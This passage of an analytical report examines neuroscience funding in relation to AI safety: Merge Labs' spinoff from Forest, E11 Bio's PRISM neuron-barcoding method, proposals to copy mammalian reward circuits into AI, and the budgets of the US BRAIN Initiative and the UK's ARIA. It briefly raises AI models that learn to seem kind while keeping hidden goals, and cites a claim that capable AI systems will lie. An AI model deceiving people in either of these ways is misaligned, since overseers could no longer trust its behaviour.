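As the work progressed, Norman began to think about a company that could take the technology further. Around September 2024, when Forest was less than two years old, the journalist who later wrote Core Memory's article put him in touch with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. This led to Merge Labs, which was announced on January 15, 2026, with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. Its co-founders are Norman, Aflalo, the Caltech professor Mikhail Shapiro, and the entrepreneurs Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig. OpenAI made the largest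 single investment, at a valuation of $850 million, according to an unnamed source in *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*.

Merge plans to go well beyond Forest's device by adding proteins to neurons, probably through gene therapy, to make the neurons' activity easier to detect with ultrasound. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and Core Memory estimates that enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take many years.

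WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* describes Merge as a spinoff of Forest, a nonprofit that will continue operating. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) says Merge began as an internal project there. Convergent says Forest and Merge will keep working together.

### Did charity pay for OpenAI's brain interface?

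One can object that donors funded a nonprofit created to produce public goods, while private investors will collect the profits. The donors paid for the early years, when failure was most likely. Two of Forest's three founders then helped start a company with the head of an AI laboratory, and that laboratory invested in it.

How serious this is depends on what Merge received from Forest. The terms don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Merge paid for any inventions, whether any license is exclusive, or whether Forest or Convergent owns shares in Merge. WIRED found that several of Merge's co-founders also have ties to Forest. If Forest licensed anything to Merge, someone without a stake in Merge should have negotiated for the nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation is also on Convergent's donor list, which makes the relationship look even closer, but the list gives no date or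 amount and nothing connects that gift to Merge.

Convergent replies that FROs are meant to lead to handovers like this. In a statement quoted by Neurotech Futures, it said that Forest's success had attracted investment on the scale needed for the next stage. Rodriques and Marblestone had already listed new companies and private investment among the hoped-for results in 2020. A brain implant also needs long clinical trials and a manufacturer. Merge's first funding round was equal to more than 60 percent of everything Convergent had raised for all its FROs, and charities were unlikely to provide that much for one device. Much of Merge's early technology comes from Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech, so Forest's donors didn't pay for all the science behind it.

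This is a good reply as far as patients are concerned, because a working implant from a company would help them more than a promising prototype at a nonprofit. It is less convincing as a defense of the public good that Convergent promises, because other scientists benefit only if they can use Forest's methods and data too. An exclusive license to Merge might satisfy the rule that an FRO should license its inventions to others without helping most researchers.

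The handover does little for AI safety so far. OpenAI writes in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested to give people a more natural way to interact with AI, and that it will work with Merge on scientific foundation models. Blania told Core Memory that people will need such devices to think more creatively and make use of very capable AI. Neither is an argument that the AI itself would be safer.

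One possible link to the roadmap is that an implant people wear all day could supply the long recordings needed to fine-tune AI on brain data. OpenAI would then be well placed to try the idea on its own models, while safety researchers elsewhere might never see the data. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any such plan. Judging by the stated purposes, the money for Forest was enabling funding, and the chance that it helps safety now depends mostly on what two companies choose to do.

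### Outside evaluations and government imitators

There seems to be no independent evaluation of FROs as a group, and most of the evidence for their success comes from the people who run them. Marblestone's list of results includes a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins, the largest map of how drugs interact with their targets, and software that helped create a new industry in AI for mathematics. The protein figure is impressive, though the team's goal is a hundredfold increase in scale. The mathematics software, Lean, already existed when Convergent chose to support it, so an evaluator would have to ask how much faster it spread because of the FRO.

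Marblestone says that scientists have extensively peer reviewed all of Convergent's FROs, but Convergent uses these reviews to guide its own projects, and they don't replace an outside comparison with what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

Governments have begun to copy the focused research organization (FRO) model. In Britain, The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* urged the government to adopt FROs in 2022, when there were few results to judge. The government's Research Ventures Catalyst later gave initial support to Bind Research, an FRO outside Convergent that studies proteins most drugs can't target. ARIA then supported two more, Meridial and Echo Labs.

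The United States has moved more slowly but may spend more. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 recommended long-term agreements with FROs, and that December the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a program of up to $1 billion for independent research teams. The program resembles the long-term block grants to institutions outside universities proposed in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, part of the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook. The Federation of American Scientists gives a figure of $10 million to $50 million a year, presumably for each lab. At the upper end, a lab would spend as much in one year as Convergent's founders budget for a large FRO's entire life.

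The federation praised the plan but warned that scientists who need publications for tenure might stay away. It has a stake in the idea because it published the 2020 proposal, when Marblestone and Rodriques were its fellows. It names AI, quantum technology and biotechnology among the fields for Tech Labs. A later White House report argues for FROs with an example closer to the model's origins. According to Neurotech Futures, the report repeatedly cites mapping a mammalian brain as work that needs a lasting team of engineers.

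## What is E11 Bio building, and how could a brain map serve AI safety?

E11 Bio, Convergent's brain-mapping FRO, is developing PRISM, a method that uses the molecular barcodes Mineault and colleagues hope will cut the cost of proofreading. E11 has tried it on a tiny piece of mouse brain. Payne, who runs E11, and Marblestone argue that a complete map would help explain where mammals get their social instincts, and that AI developers could use the answer to design safer systems.

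### Why a brain map costs billions

To map a brain, scientists follow each neuron's branches through a stack of images. The thinnest branches are too fine for an ordinary light microscope, so most maps come from electron microscopes. Because electrons don't travel far into tissue, technicians have to slice or shave the brain into very thin layers, image every layer and line the images up again. Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains*, a profile of E11 for Asimov Press, that about 20 electron microscopes would have to run around the clock for five years to image one mouse brain.

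No one has made a complete map of a mammal's brain yet. The latest fruit fly map, from September 2026, covers 166,700 neurons, and seven electron microscopes took a year to produce its images, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons.

Proofreading costs far more than imaging. The tracing software mistakenly splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two neurons into one. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,500 mouse neurons in the MICrONS project took more than a million corrections. That is nearly 700 per neuron. At the same rate, a whole mouse brain would need almost 50 billion corrections.

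Lost or damaged slices also break the map into pieces that the software can't rejoin. As of October 2025, nobody had traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue at least one millimeter long in each dimension. Payne and colleagues estimate that mapping a mouse brain would require tracing about 500 such blocks.

### How PRISM works

E11 announced PRISM in December 2024 and released the full methods and data in October 2025. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot study, which E11 ran with laboratories in London, at MIT and at a Max Planck institute in Germany.

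Payne and his coauthors compare ordinary tracing to reading a subway map printed in black and white. It is hard to tell which line is which where they cross, and color solves the problem. Scientists have colored neurons with fluorescent proteins since 2007, but that gives them a few hundred shades at most. PRISM uses protein tags that antibodies can tell apart, and it works in four steps:

1. Label the neurons. The team made 18 versions of a green fluorescent protein, each with a different short tag, and packed the gene for each version into a harmless virus. They injected the mixture into a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. A random handful of the viruses infected each neuron, which then made the matching proteins. This combination is the neuron's barcode. Since each tag is either present or absent, 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 barcodes.
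2. Enlarge the tissue. The team cut the brain into slices 50 microns thick and embedded them in a gel that swells in water. The slices grew fivefold in each direction, so a light microscope could show details that usually require an electron microscope.
3. Read the barcodes. A microscope can't distinguish 18 tags at once. The team stained the tissue with antibodies for a few tags, took images, stripped the antibodies off with heat and repeated the process, for 12 rounds of imaging in all. Five more antibodies marked proteins at synapses, the connections between neurons.
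4. Trace the neurons and repair the mistakes. Software draws each neuron's boundaries from its shape and its barcode together. The team set it to leave a neuron in pieces when in doubt, because a fragment that mixes two neurons has a muddled barcode. The software then compares nearby fragments and joins those whose barcodes match.

The barcode has to be present all the way along a neuron, or the software can't use it to identify a distant branch. *Feasibility of 3D Reconstruction of Neural Morphology Using Expansion Microscopy*, a 2017 study, proposed combining barcodes with enlarged tissue but left open whether barcodes could fill a whole cell. Unlike RNA barcodes, E11's protein barcodes do fill the cell, and their signal at the far end of a branch closely matched the signal in the cell body.

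### What the pilot showed

The pilot volume was about 10 million cubic microns and contained 298 cell bodies. Only 146 of them carried any tag. Of those, 80 percent, or about two in five of all the cell bodies, had a barcode unique within the volume.

Park and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by run length, the distance the software can follow a branch before making a mistake. Run length rose from 4.6 percent of the longest possible run with green fluorescence alone to 18 percent when the software could also use the barcodes, and the corrections needed fell from 1,466 to 690. In a smaller test area, joining fragments with matching barcodes raised run length from 45 to 61 percent of the maximum but also caused a few more false merges. This method worked better when the software could use more tags.

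They put the total improvement at about eightfold. The two gains in run length above multiply to a little over fivefold, so the eightfold figure presumably uses a different test for the second step. It also compares PRISM with single-color light images of the same tissue, so it doesn't show whether PRISM would save money. That would require a comparison with the best software for electron microscope images.

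The biggest limitation is that the team traced only neurons with barcodes. A connectome has to include every neuron and identify the ones on both sides of each synapse. The software found about 9 million synapses in the pilot volume, but if half of all neurons carry a barcode, only about a quarter of the synapses will connect two barcoded neurons. Park and colleagues leave dense tracing, which follows every neuron, for future work, and suggest combining PRISM with a stain that shows all the tissue. Other researchers have already traced neurons densely in enlarged tissue with a method called LICONN, and E11 hopes to combine it with PRISM.

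The barcodes also seem to help when tissue is missing. The team used them to reconnect branches across small real gaps and across simulated gaps of up to hundreds of microns. All these results come from a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and E11 Bio's web page for the method, *PRISM Technology*, still cited the preprint in August 2026.

### From a speck to a whole brain

Ten million cubic microns is 0.01 cubic millimeters. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimeters, or 50,000 times as much.

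*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) sets out a plan to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold a year and finish a mouse connectome within five years, by December 2029. Five tenfold increases would be enough to do this. Payne was already showing images from a hippocampus pilot when he wrote the roadmap, so the first increase should have produced about 0.1 cubic millimeters by the end of 2025. In late May 2026, the newest post on E11 Bio's blog was from October 2025 and was about sharing the existing data. E11 may have larger volumes that it hasn't released.

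A bigger volume also needs more barcodes, because neurons get their tags by chance and some end up with the same set. Park and colleagues estimate from the pilot that only half of about 5,000 barcoded cells would have a unique barcode. The software can tolerate some duplicates because it only compares fragments that are close together. Thirty tags would give about a billion combinations, which they think could be enough to label every cell in a mouse brain. The viruses would still have to reach nearly all of those cells. The neurons also have to make the proteins while the animal is alive, so the current method can't label a donated human brain.

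Balwit gives E11's goal as a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million, a hundredth of the $10 billion in a 2023 report by the medical charity Wellcome. Payne adapted the costs of each stage from the same report and explained where he expected to save money:

| Stage | Cost with electron microscopes | Expected saving | Cost after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10 times cheaper | $30 million |
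| Aligning images and tracing by software | $800 million | 10 to 100 times cheaper | $8–80 million |
| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | Nearly all of it | Depends on the errors left |

The proofreading figures are rough. Payne also gives a figure of $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14 billion to $30 billion in total.

If the first two savings work out, at most about $62 million of the $100 million would remain for proofreading, so its cost would have to fall by more than 99 percent. Even on the generous assumption that an eightfold gain in run length cuts proofreading to an eighth, it would still cost $0.9 billion to $2.6 billion. Storage could also be a problem. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress them as they come off the microscope.

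The hundredfold claim comes from E11 itself. Payne made it in 2024, and he and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that they saw a "clear path" to that reduction. Two months earlier, however, he and Marblestone had written in an essay that E11 aimed for a reduction of "an order of magnitude", or tenfold, and predicted a price of about $30 million per brain in the near future. There is little outside support for the claim. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) write in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that mouse connectomes could soon come within reach, but Huffman co-founded E11.

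E11 also has competitors. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping. If AI gets good enough at tracing neurons in gray images, proofreading will become cheaper for everyone and barcodes will matter less. Another method, Connectome-seq, avoids tracing by anchoring RNA barcodes at synapses and sequencing them to find which pairs ended up together. Its inventors have mapped connections among more than 1,000 mouse neurons, according to Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits*, and they also hope to map a whole mouse brain.

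### Who pays for E11, and for how long?

Payne and Todd Huffman founded E11 in 2021. Fickel, the Schmidts and two foundations fund it, but its budget doesn't appear to be public. Deep Tech Week's *E11 Bio*, a directory entry from May 2026, estimates that E11 has 11 to 20 employees, toward the small end for a Convergent FRO. If its budget is typical of these organizations, it is between $20 million and $50 million over E11's lifetime. That would pay for developing PRISM but not for a $100 million mouse map.

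No end date for E11 seems to be public. FROs usually last three to seven years, so E11 should finish by 2028, or by 2029 if it launched in 2022, as Balwit says. The five-year plan for a mouse brain runs to the end of 2029, so E11 would need an extension, or another organization would have to complete the map. E11's latest published plans, from October 2025, are to add more tags, extend the method to dense tracing and work with laboratories that want to try it. Anyone can already download the data and code, and nonprofit laboratories can order the DNA for the barcodes.

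Whether this counts as AI safety funding depends on whose purpose one considers. Convergent's 2025 portfolio mentions only neuroscience and health, but Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*, a fuller profile, lists four goals, the last being to simulate the brain's wiring "to power brain-inspired AI and advance AI safety". Payne has linked brain mapping to AI safety since at least 2024, when he gave a talk called "Connectomics and AI Safety" at Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*. Safety is therefore one of E11's stated purposes, though a minor one. Among the donors, only Fickel is known to have given it as a reason for funding brain research. It seems fair to class his share as possibly direct funding and the rest as enabling funding.

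### From a wiring map to a reward function

Payne and Marblestone set out their case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an August 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. It builds on Byrnes's distinction between two parts of the brain, which he calls the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the learning subsystem learns from experience, much as an artificial neural network does, while the steering subsystem is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the goals and reward signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

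AI developers also have to choose a reward function, the rule that scores what a system does during training. For chatbots, much of the reward comes from people's ratings of the answers. Payne and Marblestone worry that this trains outward behavior without changing hidden goals, so a model could end up like a sociopath who has learned to seem kind. Mammals have circuits deep in the brain that reward bonding, parenting and play. If scientists knew how these circuits worked, developers could try building something similar into AI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone discussed the broader claim that the key to the brain's abilities is its reward functions, not its architecture.

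The hard part is that the fixed circuits have to reward things an animal only learns about later. A vole, for example, isn't born knowing its future mate, so an innate circuit must somehow pick out the mate from what the rest of the brain has learned. A wiring map could show which learned signals reach that circuit.

In a hypothetical example, scientists map the brains of a prairie vole, which bonds with one partner, and a mouse, which doesn't. They find a pathway into the reward system that is strong only in the vole. They guess that it rewards being near a familiar companion, and test this by switching the pathway off in living voles. If the voles then fail to bond, the scientists write this reward rule as a formula and train simulated animals with it. An AI developer could try the formula only after these steps.

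| Step | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Find a cheap way to trace neurons | Begun: E11's pilot, for neurons with barcodes |
| Map a whole mammalian brain, including its deep regions | Not done |
| Find all the circuits behind social drives | Not done: no mammal's reward circuitry has a full map |
| Infer what those circuits reward | Conjecture |
| Turn that into a reward function and train AI with it | Conjecture |
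| Show that the trained AI is safer | Conjecture |

For the second and third steps, IFP's essay proposes a new FRO that would map five brains in five years: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Comparing species should reveal which circuits go with which social habits. Congress would pay $150 million through the National Science Foundation, including $50 million for equipment. The schedule is very fast, with a pilot volume of 10 cubic millimeters in the first year, a thousand times larger than E11's, and the first whole mouse brain map a year later.

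The last steps seem to me the weakest, and they depend on the kind of AI. Byrnes's plan is for brain-like AGI, which would have a learning part and a steering part by design, so a reward function copied from the brain would have an obvious place in it. Payne and Marblestone also want to use the results in today's leading models, which learn mostly from text. A rule that depends on a companion's smell or touch would need translating into something a language model can detect, and the essay doesn't explain how.

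Developers would also have to choose which instincts to copy. The essay includes the tree shrew partly because it is highly territorial, and its brain presumably rewards territorial behavior too. A map might help separate territorial drives from cooperative ones, but copying one without the other will be harder if they share circuits.

### Can wiring show what a circuit does?

Mineault and colleagues warn in the roadmap that most connectomes show little about how strong the connections are. Balwit also quotes Mineault saying that synapses turn over. These gaps matter a great deal for the plan above because what a circuit rewards depends on what its neurons do, which a map from a dead animal doesn't show.

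Supporters can point to a study of the fruit fly, in which researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and the University of Tübingen used a map of the fly's visual system to model how its neurons respond to what the fly sees. The model's predictions agreed well with earlier recordings, which is good evidence that wiring constrains function. However, the researchers also assumed that the system's job was to detect motion, and trained the model on that job to fill in the missing connection strengths. For a social drive, scientists are still trying to find out what the job is.

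PRISM might narrow the gap because its antibodies can show what a synapse is made of as well as where it is. In the pilot, they distinguished synapses that excite the next neuron from those that inhibit it, which is hard to do from shape alone. More antibodies could mark each neuron's type, but much would still be unknown about how strongly a connection works at a given moment.

A more modest defense is that scientists can use a map to decide where to look. Jun Axup, E11's chief operating officer, compares a first connectome to the first human genome, which served as a reference for later work. Inês de Haan Vicente, who worked on the new fly map, calls its diagram of the taste circuits a "hypothesis-generation tool" in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. A researcher studying how taste affects walking can see which neurons link the two and then interfere with them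 in a live fly.

I find this defense convincing, but it means this route to safer AI would take longer and cost more. Researchers would have to record from the candidate circuits in living voles or mice, switch them on and off, and watch how the animals behave. The milestones in Payne and Marblestone's $150 million proposal include microscopes, finished maps, an online viewer and a public "hackathon" for AI safety researchers, but no experiments on living animals.

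## What does the US BRAIN Initiative pay for?

The BRAIN Initiative is a US government program that develops tools for studying the brain. It pays for recording methods, catalogs of brain cells and work toward complete wiring maps, with the aim of understanding the brain and treating its diseases. Its 2026 budget is $429 million, more than four times the combined total that Amaranth and Starbloom report having given in grants. Nobody in the government seems to describe any of it as AI safety funding.

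The White House launched the Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative in 2013. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Science Foundation and DARPA joined first, and the intelligence research agency IARPA joined later. Neuroscientists argue each year over the budget for NIH's part, which ten of its institutes and centers run together.

### How Congress pays for it

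NIH's part is funded from two sources, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Congress puts base funding into the budgets of the ten institutes each year. It also promised a supplement in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set a different amount for each year from 2017 to 2026.

| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
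| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

The uneven Cures Act schedule caused part of the fall in funding after 2023. Congress also cut the program's base funding by $238 million in 2023, when the Cures Act supplement rose by $298 million, and didn't restore it as the supplement shrank on schedule. With the 2022 base, the program would have had $559 million in 2025 instead of $321 million.

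Senators tried to return the initiative's 2025 budget to its 2023 level, but the House left the extra money out of its bill, according to The Transmitter's *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year*. The law Congress eventually passed kept most of NIH at its 2024 level. The main exception was the Cures Act money, which fell to the scheduled amount (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

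The recovery in 2026 was also mostly due to the Cures Act's payment schedule, which accounted for $104 million of the $108 million increase. The 2026 payment was the Act's last. If Congress only maintains the base funding, the program will have $234 million in 2027, 45 percent less than in 2026 and about a third of its peak. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations have asked for $468 million, which would more than fill the gap.

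Congress had not settled BRAIN's fiscal 2027 funding by mid-November 2026. The House committee's bill would give NIH as a whole $47.3 billion, over $5 billion more than the president requested, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social scientists. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats point out that the bill contains no Cures Act money. The bill does add $62 million for the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, one of the institutes behind BRAIN, but neither summary gives BRAIN's share. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year.

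### Fewer new grants

NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience grants in 2025 than in 2024. That figure covers all NIH neuroscience, and BRAIN's smaller budget can explain only a little of the drop. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* gives multiyear funding as one cause. NIH usually pays for a grant one year at a time, but now pays for some in full at the start.

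A grant of $400,000 a year for five years usually takes $400,000 from NIH's budget in the first year. If NIH pays the full grant in advance, it needs $2 million that year, enough to start five such grants under the usual arrangement. NIH owes less in later years, so the difference should eventually even out, but laboratories that apply during the change have a much worse chance of funding. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, calls paying in advance "a de facto way of cutting the NIH". The 2026 budget law lets NIH continue multiyear funding at the 2025 level.

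NIH has also been slow to commit its money. By July 2026, three quarters of the way through the fiscal year, it had committed only about half its budget, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at the genome institute until the end of 2025, told NPR that awards she had signed came back blocked after a new political review.

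On August 31, 2026, NIH announced a BRAIN program for studying neural circuits, which offers about $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that teams had 38 days to apply. A Senate committee wants agencies to allow at least 60 days for most grants. A short deadline favors teams that already work together, and would make applying harder for a neuroscientist who first had to find a partner in AI safety.

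### Cell types, behavior and recordings

NIH says it wants to keep several large projects going despite the cuts, including the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, which catalogs the brain's cell types. Simulating a brain from its wiring requires such a catalog, because neurons of different types can behave differently even with the same connections.

Another project, the Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access, develops ways to reach specific types of cells, for example to deliver a gene. Scientists would need tools like these to test whether a circuit rewards social bonding by switching it on and off in a living animal. A newer program on brain and behavior aims to determine how the brain controls an animal's behavior. Its work is close to the large recordings of natural behavior that Mineault and colleagues ask for in their roadmap.

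BRAIN also pays for brain recordings in people. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes how Nanthia Suthana's team records from deep inside the brain while people explore virtual environments or walk in the real world. In a small pilot study of severe post-traumatic stress disorder, the team found activity in the amygdala associated with fear and traumatic memories. They then programmed implants to detect this activity and respond with electrical stimulation.

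The roadmap calls for many more hours of human recordings for fine-tuning AI, and Suthana records people going about ordinary activities. But her patients have implants because they are ill, and she looks for signs of fear because she wants to treat it. A safety researcher would probably want recordings of people making moral judgments or deciding whether to trust someone. The equipment could record this, but somebody would have to design and fund the study.

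### BRAIN CONNECTS

The program closest to E11's work is BRAIN Initiative Connectivity Across Scales, or BRAIN CONNECTS. NIH plans for it to last ten years. Teams would spend the first five developing methods fast and accurate enough to map whole brains, and the next five doing the mapping. The first calls for proposals have 2022 numbers, so the program would run until at least 2032.

NIH makes three kinds of awards. Comprehensive centers build a complete pipeline from tissue samples to published data and test it on a large piece of brain. Some of these centers work on mice, and others work on humans and other primates. Specialized projects each improve a single technology. Data centers coordinate the results.

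The specialized projects are open to new applicants, with deadlines on July 9, 2026 and February 8, 2027. NIH's call for proposals, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, sets no limit on budgets and welcomes "disruptive, and potentially risky approaches". E11's barcodes seem to fit that description. NIH will probably have to fund both rounds without Cures Act money, so it may not make many awards.

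BRAIN CONNECTS requires methods for the mouse to show which cells connect to which, synapse by synapse, over both short and long distances, while methods for humans and other primates only have to show which regions send fibers to which other regions. The program therefore isn't trying to produce the kind of human map that a neuron-by-neuron simulation would need.

The program overlaps with Payne and Marblestone's proposal to map five mammals for AI safety, since two of the five are mice. A complete mouse map would include the deep regions where they expect to find the circuits behind social drives. The other three animals, chosen for their different social habits, fit the program poorly because NIH permits other species only to test methods that work across species.

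### MICrONS

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is the best example so far of what public money can do for this field. IARPA started the project to learn how to build better AI from the brain, and the BRAIN Initiative also contributed. In April 2025, after seven years of work, the team published a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand. The map covers about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

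The Allen Institute, a Seattle research center that led part of the project, says in a podcast that scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded neurons in a mouse while it watched video clips. The institute then took 95 million electron microscope images of the same piece of brain. A group at Princeton used AI to trace the cells through the images and rebuild them in three dimensions.

MICrONS matters less for its size than for combining activity recordings with a wiring map of the same neurons. Nuno da Costa of the Allen Institute compares this to a party, where following the conversations would take both a recording of what people said and a list of who talked to whom. With both kinds of data, scientists can check a guess about what a circuit does against its actual wiring. This partly answers the objection that a map of a dead brain can't show function, but only for one small area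 devoted to vision.

Even this map is unfinished. Tolias, who worked on MICrONS before leading Enigma, says in the podcast that people had proofread the long output fibers of only about 1,000 of the tens of thousands of neurons.

MICrONS also shows how enabling funding can contribute to AI safety research. IARPA and BRAIN helped pay for the mouse recordings, which Tolias's group used to train digital twins. Amaranth later extended the work with a $30 million grant to Enigma, made partly with AI safety in mind. Judging by their stated goals, IARPA and BRAIN did not fund the recordings for that purpose.

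### Is safety among the official aims?

NIH says BRAIN's results help scientists understand healthy and diseased brains and could lead to precise treatments. Montojo, who has supported the initiative for more than a decade at two private foundations, likewise describes its products as tools, knowledge and potential therapies. AI safety doesn't appear in NIH's list of research priorities or in its call for BRAIN CONNECTS. NIH asks for ethical research, and BRAIN has a neuroethics working group, but neuroethics deals with questions such as how to treat patients with brain implants.

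The House committee mentions AI several times in its 2027 report on NIH. According to COSSA, it discusses a general AI strategy for the agency and the use of AI in research on particular diseases.

One goal of MICrONS was to make AI more capable by building systems that recognize patterns and draw inferences more as brains do. Tolias adds a safety argument of his own. He says engineers are building very intelligent systems by brute force without understanding how they think, and that there is evidence such systems will lie. If scientists could compare a digital twin of a brain with an artificial network, they might find principles that make both easier to interpret. In the same conversation, he calls neural data combined with behavior a possible "nuclear fuel for AI", which sounds more like an argument for capability than for safety.

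The National Science Foundation has come closer to considering safety. In August 2025 it gathered about seventy researchers and program managers for a workshop on NeuroAI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and lists three gaps in current AI that neuroscience could help close: it can't handle the physical world, learns in a way that leaves it brittle, and wastes energy and data.

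Safety comes up in their solutions, though it isn't one of the three. Zador and colleagues want robots to have layers of control, as animals do. An animal's reflexes pull it away from danger while its cortex plans. In a robot, the lowest layers would carry mathematical guarantees of safe behavior. They also propose sensors that work like pain, to stop a robot from hurting itself or someone else. For self-driving cars and surgical robots, they want AI that tracks its own uncertainty. Most of this is what DeepMind calls robustness, and some is what it calls assurance.

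They say less about specification, the problem of getting AI to do what people meant. They argue that current AI has no real sense of right and wrong, and that something like emotions could help a system learn from its mistakes. They hope that in 10 to 20 years robots will be able to recognize the ethical and safety implications of their own actions. This resembles the plan to copy social drives from the brain, but they give no method for choosing the drives or checking the result.

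A separate paragraph on ethics and safety covers liability, the manipulation of users, and how regulators could certify a machine that keeps learning. Safety here is a condition that NeuroAI has to meet, while the main reason given for funding the field is that it could produce the next generation of AI designs. Zador also wrote a chapter of the safety roadmap, so he evidently thinks the same research can serve both AI design and safety. But a program aimed at the workshop's three gaps could succeed completely by producing a cheap, dexterous robot that learns quickly, whatever the robot's goals.

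### What would AI safety lose if BRAIN shrank?

By the definitions used for the other funders, the BRAIN Initiative's entire budget is enabling funding rather than direct funding. NIH would make the same cell atlas and mouse maps, and judge applications by the same standards, if AI safety didn't exist as a field. Whether a total includes enabling funding makes a large difference, because one year of BRAIN's budget equals about 14 Enigma grants.

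AI safety could still lose a lot if the program shrank. The $195 million that ends with the Cures Act is about twice the total Amaranth and Starbloom report having given in grants, so Fickel couldn't replace it for long. Five of the roadmap's proposals need new brain recordings or a connectome, and BRAIN pays for both. The others, including using neuroscience methods to interpret AI models, could continue without BRAIN's money.

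Those five proposals' share of the loss would depend on what NIH protects. The agency has singled out BRAIN CONNECTS and the cell atlas for long-term support, which is encouraging, but the program's supporters mostly defend it to Congress by talking about treatments. If NIH needs to show results for patients, it may find it easier to delay a mouse connectome than a brain implant trial.

BRAIN CONNECTS isn't due to start mapping whole brains until its second five years, so a cut in 2027 would mainly delay results that were already unlikely before the end of the decade. Someone who expects very powerful AI by 2028 therefore has little reason to mind the cut, but for someone who expects it in the late 2030s, it could mean losing the map that much of the later research depends on.

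A donor who cares about AI safety can get more from BRAIN by paying for what NIH leaves out. The mouse in MICrONS watched action films, and a similar experiment could include the adversarial images that the roadmap calls for. That would take extra recording time and someone to analyze the results, but the public program would already have paid for the microscopes and most of the staff. Mapping a prairie vole would cost far more, though still less than if NIH hadn't first paid to develop the method in mice.

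## What does the UK's ARIA pay for?

Unlike the BRAIN Initiative, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds AI safety research as well as brain research. It has committed £119 million to two programs that develop devices for reading and changing brain activity, and £59 million to an AI safety program called Safeguarded AI. ARIA runs the brain programs separately from Safeguarded AI, and it doesn't seem to have published any argument that the brain research could make AI safer.

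### How ARIA chooses what to fund

An Act of Parliament created ARIA, which is modelled on the US agency DARPA and sponsored by the government's science department. ARIA looks for research that could matter a great deal but may well fail. It warns in *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* that many of its teams "will fail to meet their target".

ARIA hires scientists and engineers as program directors and gives each a lot of freedom. A director begins with an "opportunity space". According to Carolan's *Scalable Neural Interfaces*, this is a field that must be important if its ideas are right, under-explored for its potential, and ready for new people or money to make a difference. Within a space, the director can set up a program, which spreads tens of millions of pounds over several years and many teams. ARIA also gives seed grants of up to £500,000 for single ideas.

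ARIA's directors write a thesis for each program before inviting applications. These theses are the best evidence of why ARIA funds what it does, because the director who writes one usually also runs the program.

On August 3, 2026, ARIA merged its 14 spaces into seven, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). The brain space kept its name, Scalable Neural Interfaces. The AI safety space, Mathematics for Safe AI, became part of a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

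### Two programs on brain interfaces

Jacques Carolan, an applied physicist and neuroscientist, directs ARIA's work on the brain. His first program, Precision Neurotechnologies, has £69 million over four years and supports 19 teams. ARIA announced most of them in January 2025.

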